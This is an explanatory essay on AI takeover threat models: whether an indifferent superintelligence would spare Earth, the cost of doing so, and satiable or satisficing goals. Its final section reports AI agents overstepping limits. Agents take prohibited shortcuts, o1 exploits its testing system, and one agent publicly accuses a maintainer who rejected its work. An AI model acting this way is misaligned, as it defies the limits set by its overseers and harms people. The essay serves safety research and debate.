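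The question about needs covers sunlight, breathable air, farmland, fresh water and a tolerable temperature. It includes side effects as well as deliberate use. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might build its first space infrastructure on the Earth's surface, with swarms of chemical rockets or railguns, and spoil the atmosphere in the process. The answer to this question matters most to whether people survive, and we can't infer it from the label "indifferent" or "departing".

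Restrictions on people are a separate question from killing and power. Van Belle distinguishes limits on freedom from killing and enslaving people, and calls them a weaker version of slavery, while noting that any form of government also limits freedom. The limits Van Belle describes would protect the environment, other beings, or people from themselves, for instance by preventing wars. A departed system that banned AI research would instead be protecting its own project. A researcher might not be able to tell the two kinds of ban apart, but the system would have a reason to lift only the first kind if it turned out to hurt people.

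The restrictions a system imposes and the power it holds are easy to confuse because both can be called "control". Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive map of 34 possible AI futures, has one axis for how much control humans keep and another for how well they fare. A system that could rule but never does and one that forbids all spaceflight both reduce human control, but daily life under them would differ. The map also has no axis for the system's motive.

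The last question is how much of space the system leaves to people. It might claim none of it, a few asteroids, the whole Solar System, or everything it can reach. People could live undisturbed for a million years and still lose most of what humanity might have become. Soares also treats survival and the future separately. He thinks a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and, at best, leave people as something like zoo animals.

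Claims and restrictions can overlap, so it helps to define the system's claim as the matter and energy it takes, and to count a ban on leaving the Earth as a restriction. Even without a restriction, people may be free to fly to the asteroid belt but find that the system has already taken everything they could use there.

### Six cases

The table applies the questions to six cases. Most of the answers follow from how each case is described, and none of them indicate how likely such a system is.

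| Case | Weight on people | Decisive power over them | Uses what they need | Restricts them | Claim beyond Earth | Is it indifferent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in mathematics on a small power supply | None | No, while its means stay small | No | No | None | Yes |
| Leaves and places no restriction | None | Yes, though it may act with a delay | No | No | Whatever its project takes | Yes |
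| Leaves but posts a guard | None, unless the guard costs more than killing people would | Yes | No | Yes | Whatever its project takes | Yes, though it interferes |
| Encloses the Sun but keeps a gap for Earth | Slightly positive, or positive for something else on Earth | Yes | It controls the sunlight but lets enough through | Not necessarily | Nearly all of the Sun's output, at least | Probably not, though it looks so |
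| Expands into space and consumes Earth on the way | None | Yes | Yes | No longer matters | Everything it can reach | Yes, though it looks hostile |
| Keeps away out of respect for human independence | Positive | Yes | No | No | Little enough to leave people room | No, though it looks so |

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an AI similar to the mathematician. It escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, about enough to run a small electric heater, and bothers nobody. If the AI cares only about theorems, it is indifferent in the full sense, with no preference about whether humanity flourishes or disappears. But its lack of decisive power depends on the size of the panel, and if it meets a conjecture it cannot settle with a kilowatt, its goals give it a reason to want more electricity.

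The system that leaves without restrictions gives people the same weight, but it has far more power. If it can build factories out of asteroids, it can also send machines back to Earth or direct an asteroid at it. We also need to know why it placed no restrictions. It might be so far ahead that no rival built on Earth could ever catch up. Without such a reason, it may impose restrictions as soon as a laboratory starts work on a competitor.

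The guard is what Turchin and Denkenberger call an "AI nanny". They write that if people still tried to build a second AI or attack the system's collectors, the indifferent AI "would stop being indifferent" and would probably sterilise the Earth. Its means would then be hostile, but its final goals would be as indifferent to people as before.

The guard may also be evidence about the system's goals. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart sounds much easier than building surveillance good enough to catch every attempt at a rival superintelligence. If he is right, a system that chose surveillance anyway would be spending extra effort to keep people alive, so it would have some reason to want them around and might not be indifferent. If guarding people is easier than killing them, the guard is no evidence that the system cares about them.

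A similar inference applies if the system surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors that captures most of its light, but leaves a gap so that sunlight reaches Earth. Yudkowsky points out that leaving the gap means giving up a little energy, and that the system would have no reason to do this unless it cared somewhat about something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight.

A lasting gap in the collectors is also hard to explain as an accident. The Earth moves around the Sun, and collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster, so the system would have to keep rearranging them to let sunlight reach the Earth. Still, the system might be fond of rainforests rather than people, who would benefit because they live on the same planet. It might also keep the Earth lit for an experiment, in which case it could be indifferent to humanity and might close the gap when the experiment ended.

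The system that consumes the Earth is also indifferent, although it is by far the most destructive of the six. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that uses up the planet for some purpose of its own and kills everyone in the process, which doesn't require ill will. Suppose the system dismantles the planet for metal to build starships. If it would have done the same to an empty planet, the deaths are a side effect and the system isn't hostile. If it first kills people to stop them from interfering, it is hostile as well as indifferent.

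The system that keeps away out of respect gives human independence positive weight, even though it looks like the most complete case of indifference because it asks for nothing and never answers. On Sparrow's view, it would still dominate people, since only its own goals stop it from changing its policy. He doubts that a system designed so that it could never want to act against people would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Luck replies that agents can have limits of this kind, since a decent person cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun and is still fully an agent.

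### Answers that move a case to another category

Changing one answer often turns one of these cases into another. If the system that left without restrictions starts to forbid AI research, it becomes the guarded case. If it starts to dismantle the Earth, it becomes the consuming case, even if the weight it gives to people has never changed.

An observer may not be able to see a change in how much weight the system gives to human interests. Someone watching the asteroid belt from Earth could see the same warm patches whether the system had no interest in people or had left for their benefit. The observer could tell these cases apart only when the system's interests conflicted with people's. If its collectors began to dim the Sun, a system that respected human independence would have a reason to move them, while an indifferent system would move them only if that helped its project. Requests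 for help are a poorer test, because a system that values human self-government might refuse them on principle.

The answer to one question can also determine the answer to another. A system that claims all of the Sun's light has taken what people need, unless it lets enough light reach the Earth or supplies them with energy in some other way. A guard that permanently keeps everyone on Earth cuts people off from the rest of the universe, even if the system claims only one asteroid. A scenario description that includes a very large claim on resources but no effect on the Earth is incomplete.

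None of the six cases has a negative weight, which would mean that the system wants people dead or suffering for its own sake, for example because its makers programmed it to torture them. Turchin and Denkenberger list this possibility separately from the AI that ignores humanity. They are right to separate the two, because a system with that goal would have a motive to come back even if it needed nothing from the Earth.

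### Common errors

The fact that a system has done no harm does not establish its motive. The mathematician, the system that left and the respectful one all leave people unharmed, but only the respectful one cares about them. Yudkowsky makes a related point about an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to run the universe. Nobody has ever offered it to him, so his apparent lack of interest proves little. Likewise, a system's leaving the Sun alone proves little if it has never been able to take it. Better evidence comes from occasions when the system could have gained something by harming people and didn't, provided that it had no reason to hold back other than concern for them.

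People also make the reverse mistake of inferring hatred from harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that psychological descriptions can make danger seem to depend on machines developing human-like hostility. Someone who classifies the consuming system as "AI that hates us" will look for signs of anger, but the system will start mining without showing any.

Another error is to treat a temporary state as the final outcome. A half-built Dyson swarm still lets much of the sunlight reach Earth through its gaps, so an observer at that stage could easily mistake a system that will go on to block the light for one that spares Earth on purpose. Similarly, a system devoted to mathematics may stay small only because it hasn't yet met a problem hard enough to make it expand.

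The rest of the world can change even if the system doesn't. Yudkowsky expects that OpenAI would call the AI in the woods a failure and build a new one. Cappelen and colleagues expect laboratories to respond in much the same way if an AI leaves harmlessly. A description of the AI in the woods could therefore stay accurate forever but still describe the future poorly, because it leaves out any later systems.

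A simple precaution is to answer the questions twice, once for the present and once for the time when the system has taken all the matter and energy it ever will. If the answers differ, the scenario is a sequence of cases. The later answers should determine its place in a list of final outcomes, though the earlier ones would be necessary for compiling a list of warning signs.

Finally, a system that has left Earth may still have power over it. Distance can delay its actions without preventing them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might exterminate people in advance if it thought they posed even the smallest threat to its plans, and it would not need to be nearby to do this. To give up its power, the system would have to lose the means of acting on Earth, for example by moving so far away that people could prepare a defence before anything it sent arrived. Leaving may even increase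 its power. If it went to space for energy and keeps building there, it could do more to Earth each year.

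## What sparing Earth would cost a system that does not care about humans

A superintelligence that does not care about humans would give up very little by sparing Earth, probably less than a billionth of what it could otherwise have. Earth is a small planet in a large solar system, and many people expect a system that can build factories in space to leave humanity alone because it could get nearly everything it wants elsewhere. People on both sides of the debate accept that the sacrifice would be tiny. They disagree about whether that protects anyone from a system that has no wish to make it.

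### The argument from abundance

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth. In space, a solar panel can face the Sun all the time, without clouds or night, and machines don't need the air, warmth and food that make space so expensive for people. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), materials that are relatively scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids, the Moon and other planets. Earth's matter is also harder to use in space, because lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 kilowatt-hours of energy, compared with almost none on a small asteroid.

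Van Belle expects a superintelligence to find better resources in space than on Earth. Van Belle adds that even humans, who are selfish, set aside large areas of land for conservation, and that a sufficiently advanced system could probably keep people well using a negligible share of its resources.

Oliver Kornetzke makes a longer version of this argument in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that the system is autonomous, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it regards people as a threat because they could shut it down. He argues that it still wouldn't necessarily exterminate us, since a superintelligence would have many other strategies. It could negotiate, deter attacks, make itself indispensable or leave. He sees little sense in fighting "8+ billion territorial primates" over a single planet when the rest of the solar system is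 unoccupied.

Kornetzke also argues that anyone who imagines a system escaping containment, defeating governments and seizing infrastructure has already assumed technology far beyond ours. It would be arbitrary to then limit that system to present-day physics when it looks for a way to avoid conflict. It might find sources of energy, or places to go, that nobody has thought of.

This is a fair complaint about arguments that treat the system's options as fixed, but greater ability makes every plan easier, including taking Earth. A system that can easily leave would probably not find eight billion people much of an obstacle either. Kornetzke's advice best suits a system of middling ability, one that can reach space but would still face a dangerous fight on Earth.

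Nearly all the energy is in space, but a large part of the easily accessible rock and metal is on Earth. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. A system building only a few million computers would not need Earth, but for one building as much as it can, Earth is the largest body of rock and metal within easy reach.

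### How much sunlight Earth receives

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the argument in 2024, after supporters of faster AI development had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. His reply starts from a piece of geometry. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The planet therefore receives this fraction of the Sun's light:

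π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Earth's radius (*R*) is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun (*d*) is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts out of 3.8 × 10²⁶. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) independently reach the same figure in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*.

If a system surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm and leaves a gap for Earth, it gives up about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. If he spent $77 on something, it would be mainly because he wanted it, and his wealth would explain very little. Even if he gave money away at random, a particular stranger would be unlikely to receive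 any, since he would run out after about two billion gifts and there are far more possible ways to spend $77.

One objection is that rich people do give money away. Yudkowsky replies that he uses the analogy only to challenge the step from "the solar system is large" to "people are safe even if the system doesn't care about them," not to make a claim about Arnault's generosity. Someone who answers that the system might be kind is making a different argument, in which the size of the solar system matters little.

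Keeping people alive could take far less energy than leaving them their sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 8 × 10¹¹ watts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. On Arnault's scale, that is less than a twentieth of a cent, compared with $77 for all of Earth's sunlight. This is a bare minimum, because growing food wastes most of the sunlight it uses and people want more than food. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 633 exajoules a year, humanity now uses about 25 times as much energy as its bodies need, which is still less than an eight-thousandth of Earth's sunlight.

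Yudkowsky uses the small number to argue against his opponents. If engineers could build a system that wanted to keep people alive, he says, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because a small fraction of Earth's sunlight would be enough.

### Whether people could pay for it

People might hope to trade their labor to the system for sunlight. This hope usually rests on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants thirty hot dogs and thirty buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes thirty extra buns and swaps them for fifteen Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries gain from the trade,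 even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

The arithmetic compares trading with working alone and leaves out the option of taking what the other side has. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's fields if that saved two.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 essay, states the assumption behind Ricardo's law of comparative advantage: each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. A country that refuses can fall back on its own production, but a party that refuses a conqueror may be killed. The essay also corrects Yudkowsky's example that Ricardo's law didn't keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrived. This is true, but horses had never traded with their owners and couldn't opt out, so the law never applied to them. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they may have grown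 richer still by taking the land, and Ricardo's law doesn't rule this out.

Even a worker who can't be robbed has to be useful enough to justify the resources that keep them alive. Suppose crops turn one per cent of the sunlight on a field into food, which is a generous estimate. Feeding one person at 100 watts then takes 10,000 watts of sunlight, from which solar panels with an efficiency of 20 per cent would generate 2,000 watts of electricity. The person would have to be more useful to the system than the machinery that 2,000 watts could run. *The Problem*, a 2025 overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, expresses doubt that people would be. To get research done, a system can build more computers and run more copies of itself instead of hiring scientists.

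The most careful economic case for restraint is by Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson's system gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own and produce. If there are rival systems and people can flee from one to another, each system has a reason to take less. If there is only one system and nobody can escape, it has to choose between two policies. It can seize everything at once, for a gain of *S*, after which discouraged people produce so little that later seizures bring in only *s* each period. Or it can tax people and collect a moderate amount, *T*, in every period. How much the system values the next period compared with this one is its discount factor, *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

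*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the future income that seizing everything would destroy, and the right side is the extra gain from seizing it today. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the system taxes rather than seizing everything if *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital system to be this patient because it can restore itself from backups and has most of its existence ahead of it.

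People would survive under this system, but it would tax them and never trade with them, because it gains more from taxing. It has a reason to keep them only while they produce something it can't get elsewhere with fewer resources. Thompson argues that people would produce such things, because a superintelligence has better uses for its processing power than making zinc. This argument holds if processing power is scarce. If the system can build a simple mining robot whenever it wants one, people have to compete with the robot.

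In another of Thompson's cases, one close to the asteroid story, the system has a single opportunity to take what people have, and they respond by producing only enough to live on. The system could pay them in advance to produce more. If it is too impatient to wait for the goods, it ignores them, because they have so little that the energy and attention needed to rob them would bring in more elsewhere. But the model covers only the taking of what people produce. Thompson doesn't model a system that wants farmland, sunlight or the ore under a town, which would be there even if everyone stopped working.

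### Both at once

In Thompson's model, a system ignores people because it has something better to do. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligence could pursue the better option without giving up the lesser one. They compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. Both chimpanzee species are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people care about chimpanzees and few wish them harm. People have plenty of land elsewhere, but this hasn't saved the chimpanzees' forests, since nobody has to give up a farm in one place to clear a forest in another.

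If this is right, Jupiter's greater resources would not keep Earth safe. A system that can keep building machines will collect resources wherever the gain outweighs the effort. Earth would be safe only if its resources weren't worth the effort of collecting, and that is much harder to believe than that better resources exist elsewhere.

While the system has few machines, each one it sends to Earth is one fewer in the asteroid belt. A system already established in space might therefore leave Earth alone at first, for ordinary economic reasons. Those reasons weaken as its machines multiply and fill the best sites in space.

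Yudkowsky and Soares describe Earth as "ground zero" because even a system that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources has to start here, and the most straightforward way to get them is to use up Earth's resources first. The system could reach its goals without making the planet uninhabitable, but if it doesn't care about people, it has no particular reason to make the effort.

The damage done in the early stage depends on how much industry the system needs on Earth before its industry in space can grow by itself. In the asteroid story it needed a few rocket launches and one small factory that could make more factories, so nearly all the growth took place far from people. But making computer chips now takes a worldwide network of specialised suppliers. If a superintelligence couldn't shrink that network to something a rocket can carry, it would have to build or take over a large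 industrial base on Earth before it left. It would also have a reason to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that an industry already in space has an advantage over any that follows, because latecomers have to climb out of Earth's gravity.

Current plans for computing in orbit give limited evidence about the cost of the first step. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Companies hope that these would get near-constant sunlight and radiate their heat into space without straining power grids or using large amounts of water. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper gives no launch costs. The plans show that some companies think the step is worth trying with human technology, but not that it is cheap. They also depend on factories on Earth for the chips, satellites and rockets.

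### Shade and heat

The system could make Earth uninhabitable without landing a machine on it. If its collectors orbit between Earth and the Sun and cover all directions evenly, Earth loses the same share of sunlight that they capture. A swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times the power that reaches Earth, and people would hardly notice the dimming. The abundance argument works well for a swarm of this size.

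If the collectors captured a tenth of the Sun's output, Earth would cool by about seven degrees Celsius, enough for an ice age, because a planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, varies roughly with the fourth root of the heat it receives. The cooling would be milder if the collectors radiated their waste heat towards Earth as infrared. With a complete swarm of collectors, the planet might even stay warm, but it would be dark, and crops can't grow on infrared.

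A system that kept growing could pass from the harmless stage to the lethal one fairly quickly. The Sun emits about two billion times the energy Earth receives, but that is only 31 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if humanity's energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about two centuries. Machines that copied themselves every year would get there from the same starting point in less than fifty years. A huge supply of energy therefore delays the conflict over Earth's sunlight by less than its size suggests, unless the system stops increasing its energy use.

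Industry on Earth has a tighter limit, because almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of more heat only by becoming hotter. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect heat that was arriving anyway, whereas fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat. Nachtrieb and Smith use the term "Kelvin limit" for the point at which the planet would have to reach 100°C to radiate the extra heat away. They calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year would reach this limit in 67 years.

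That number is not much use as a forecast because it assumes that all human energy use starts growing as fast as AI's electricity demand has recently grown. AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Counting doublings is more informative because it doesn't depend on the growth rate. The Kelvin limit is between fourteen and fifteen doublings from today's energy use. People would be in danger long before that, because after about nine doublings the extra heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by roughly seven degrees.

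*The Problem* warns that waste products and heat from rapidly multiplying machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. For heat alone to do this so quickly, an industry the size of today's world economy would have to double about every two weeks. Algae can double faster than that, but no factory comes close. If industry doubled every year, the same warming would take nine years, giving the system time to move its heavy industry into space.

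The system would eventually have to leave Earth even if it did not care about people, because overheating is bad for machines too. Heat therefore limits how much it can gain by staying. But machines can tolerate much higher temperatures than crops can, so the system might not leave until it was too late for people.

### The cost of a delay

A system with plans beyond the solar system gives up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, because this galaxy alone has more than a hundred billion stars. Its main loss from sparing people is time, since taking care not to kill them slows it down at the start. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a system that sets out later can reach slightly fewer of them.

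Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, roughly estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that such a delay would deprive the system of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. This is plausible because distant galaxies become unreachable over billions of years, and a month is less than a ten-billionth of even one billion years.

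How much the system would give up depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt distinguishes between keeping Earth's environment intact, keeping people alive in shelters on a ruined planet, and keeping people only as uploads, which are computer emulations made by scanning their brains.

| What the system preserves | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that Earth receives | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
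| Energy for eight billion bodies and nothing else | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth of long-run resources |
| People's bodies, perhaps in shelters | Less than preserving Earth, and probably under a month's delay |
| People as uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth of long-run resources, or less |

The ways of keeping people in existence that use the fewest resources don't leave Earth alone. A system prepared to give up a trillionth of its resources for people, but not a billionth, might scan everyone's brain and then boil the oceans. So even if human survival would take almost none of the system's resources, people might not carry on with their lives as they do in the asteroid story.

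Greenblatt describes two situations in which a system would give up much more by sparing Earth. An impatient system might value the next few weeks so highly that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of everything it wanted. And if several AI systems were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, one that paused to spare people might lose a substantial share of resources to its rivals. The small figures therefore apply best to a patient system with no rivals.

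### What is in dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence wouldn't have to give up very much to leave people alone. But it would have to give up something, so it would need a reason. Greenblatt accepts this too. He expects that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He is considerably more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about human survival because he thinks such systems would probably have a small motive, whether from slight concern for people or from deals with others who care about them.

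Van Belle and Kornetzke both emphasise the abundance of resources in space, but they too rely on motives. Van Belle assumes that a superintelligence will have moral beliefs. Kornetzke suggests that it might value the biosphere as a library that took four billion years to write. Without such motives, the abundance argument has to show that a system with no concern for people would do better by leaving them alone.

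A system that does not care about humans might leave Earth unmined for centuries and still block its sunlight while building something else. Taking Earth apart requires machines and effort, and the system may have easier sites in space. But a growing swarm of solar collectors would block Earth's light unless the system made an effort to keep a gap open, and the small size of Earth's share of sunlight does not give it a reason to do so.

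## Whether limited goals or slight concern would lead a system to leave humans alone

Sparing the Earth would use very little of a superintelligence's resources, but the system would still need a reason to do it. It might have one even if it were far from aligned. Its goals might all be satiable, meaning that it can fully meet them and then gains nothing from more resources. Or it might have slight concern for humans, meaning that it values their survival a little, enough to spend perhaps a billionth of its resources on it.

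### Goals that a system can fully meet

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on satisfied AIs, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could have many satiable goals, like people's desire for oxygen. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on land don't keep stockpiling oxygen canisters. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect the AI to want everything, because one insatiable goal is enough. Similarly, a person who has all the oxygen they need may go on looking for ways to improve the world for as long as they live.

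Suppose a system has a hundred goals. Ninety-nine of them need a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and the last always gains a little from more energy. The system can meet the ninety-nine with less than a millionth of a billionth of the Sun's output, and the last goal gives it a reason to use all the rest.

Yudkowsky thinks something like this is probable, because he expects current training methods to give an AI a messy collection of goals, perhaps a hundred, at least one of which would gain from every extra unit of energy. The probability depends on how common such goals are. If each of the hundred has a 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are satiable is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being insatiable, that chance is about 90 per cent. The goals may also not be independent.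 If training limited all of them in the same way, a system with a hundred goals would be hardly more dangerous than a system with one.

Yudkowsky doubts that training would produce a system with limited goals. He argues that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with extra mechanisms to limit it in space, time and effort, and that training tends to find simpler goals. This claim about training is a conjecture, and much of his argument depends on it.

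Even a system with a single modest goal could keep finding uses for more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. Once it has painted the car, it can use more energy to become more certain that the car is red, and to build defences so that nobody ever paints it blue. A system that wants to guard something until the end of time can use any amount of matter, since aliens might arrive millions of years from now.

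The gains in these examples are extremely small, however. If the system is 99.9999 per cent sure that the car is red and will stay red, further action can gain it at most a millionth of what it wants. That is reason enough to take over the solar system if doing so carries no risk. But if the attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war in which somebody blew up the car, the system would do better not to try. A nearly satisfied system therefore has good reason to avoid a fight, at least until it is strong enough to be sure of winning. It might also decide that leaving people alone was the greater risk, because they could build a rival superintelligence that wanted the car to be blue.

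One proposal relies on the same caution. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, concludes in his interview with Wiblin that developers should train such systems to be very risk averse and pay them for their work, and that people should build institutions that let humans make credible contracts with AIs. Suppose a system values a modest, reliable wage at 0.9, control of everything at 1 and destruction at 0. It will keep working for the wage unless its chance of a successful takeover is above 90 per cent. A system that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would attempt a takeover even with a very small chance of success, because the wage would be worth almost nothing compared with a galaxy. The wage offers the least protection against the system in the asteroid story, because nobody can stop that system and its chance of success is close to 1.

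A satiable goal can also be very large. A system that would be content with one galaxy might want this one.

### Why "good enough" may not last

Some people hope for a system that doesn't try very hard. An agent *satisfices* if it accepts any plan whose expected result reaches some threshold, without searching for the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, that a superintelligence that satisfices would not stay safe, because it might build another one that tried hard.

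Suppose a satisficing system has to prove a thousand theorems. It could prove them itself, or it could build a second system that proves as many theorems as possible. Both plans meet the threshold of a thousand theorems, so the threshold gives the first system no reason to reject the second plan, even though that plan may end with the Earth converted into computers. If building the second system is the easier plan to find, the first system may well choose it.

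A lazy system, which dislikes effort itself, is worse in this respect. It has a reason to build a hard-working servant, since the servant would spare it all future work. It also wouldn't mind removing its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

Developers could try to train this behaviour out. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a longer *If Anyone Builds It* page, imagines a large international project that gives an AI practice problems and penalises it for doing too much or for persisting when a problem takes too much effort. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be "something like a surface patch" that would fail once developers had pushed the AI to the point where it could cure cancer and redesign itself. They again appeal to simplicity, arguing that changing the world in a certain direction is a simple plan, whereas changing it a little, stopping at the right point and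 never building anything that goes further is a complicated one. Yudkowsky compares this with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. Programmers could write a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once a win is assured, but it would be more complicated, because the general search for winning positions already makes the program fight for every pawn.

A satisficing system might build a dangerous successor, but whether it would depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans. If its goal is to prove a thousand theorems, building a superintelligence is risky because the system would have an alignment problem of its own. A successor with slightly different goals might never prove the theorems, or might switch off its maker. For an easy task, the system could be more certain of success if it did the work itself. The danger is greater with hard tasks, where a more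 capable helper is worth the risk, and these are the tasks laboratories want superintelligence for.

### The argument that a superintelligence would end up doing nothing

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every state of the world. People who design an AI write this rule themselves. Menezes argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI will discover how to rewrite the rule and will stop acting once it has done so.

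He illustrates this with a sliding puzzle that has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. The aim is to put the tiles in order in as few moves as possible. If *n* is the number of steps taken so far, the system's score is:

100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and −*n* otherwise

From a position two moves from the solution, the best possible score is 98. If the system can also change the scoring rule, it can give every position an infinite score, which no sequence of moves can beat. The system then stops working and leaves the tiles where they are.

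Menezes thinks that safeguards can only delay this, because a superintelligence is by definition more capable than its designers and can find ways around their protections that they could never have thought of. Evolved systems are different, because an organism that rewrote its desires and sat still would die out and others would take its place. Menezes therefore expects evolved superintelligences to put their own persistence before everything else, which makes them dangerous to humans.

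He therefore argues that, paradoxically, making it harder for a superintelligence to rewrite its own utility function makes the system more dangerous. A designed superintelligence might set off an evolutionary process, such as a population of competing programs, before it learns to do the rewriting, and better protection leaves more time for this to happen. He also accepts that the usual dangers apply to any system more intelligent than people but not yet intelligent enough to get past its protections.

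The main difficulty with Menezes's argument is which rule the system uses to judge the rewriting. The rewriting scores infinity under the new rule but −1 under the original, because it takes one step and leaves the tiles out of order. Solving the puzzle scores 98 under the original rule. A system whose goal is to put the tiles in order would therefore refuse to change the rule, for the same reason that a system calculating pi would resist becoming a composer. Menezes's argument works for a system whose goal is a high score, whatever the score measures. Designers might build such a system by accident, but he gives no reason to think every designed system would be like this.

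Even a system that cares only about its score might still be harmful. If it wanted to keep a large but finite number in its memory for as long as possible, it would have a reason to guard that number until the end of time. Menezes's system avoids this because no event can lower its score after the change. But with a constant score, it has no preference between acting and doing nothing, so whatever it has already started may continue. In the asteroid story, the factories would go on making factories after the system that designed them no longer had any preference. The copies that reproduced fastest would become the most common, so the system would have started the kind of evolutionary process that Menezes fears.

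Laboratories would also discard an AI that did nothing and try again. Over many rounds, this would select for systems that keep working, which makes the line between designed and evolved systems less clear than Menezes suggests. Menezes himself says the argument fails if conscious beings behave in ways that maximising a utility function can't explain.

### Whether current AI agents stop

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 recorded how AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, stop working or exceed their instructions. These evaluations are only loosely relevant to satiable goals, meaning goals that can be fully met. A direct test would give an agent such a goal and easy access to spare computing power, then record whether it took any after it had finished.

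The closest evidence on gathering resources comes from agents that hadn't yet finished their tasks. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. In another, it could meet a deadline by using a privileged account that nobody had assigned to it. Across all the tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official route was blocked and the agent couldn't succeed without the shortcut. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the agents mostly broke the rules to get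 what the task required, which isn't evidence that they would seek more than that.

The same is true of a 2024 episode that Yudkowsky cites as a warning. OpenAI was testing whether its model o1 could break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. The software had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing system, started the software itself and had it print the text. This is good evidence that a model can persist in pursuing a goal, but it doesn't show what goals the model has afterwards.

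Agents sometimes exceed their instructions in ordinary use. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 7.5 per cent of reports described an agent going beyond the scope of its task. Another 0.6 per cent described an agent delegating too much, for example by creating unnecessary sub-agents, which is a small-scale version of the lazy system and its servant. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assigns 261 of its 695 incidents to actions beyond what the user asked for or intended. After a software project rejected one agent's contribution because an AI had written it, the agent looked up the person responsible and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Both collections consist of failures, so these figures don't show how often agents overreach in general. What counts as overreach also depends on the request. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic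 settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that an agent told to "fix the build" has more latitude than one told to fix a particular test.

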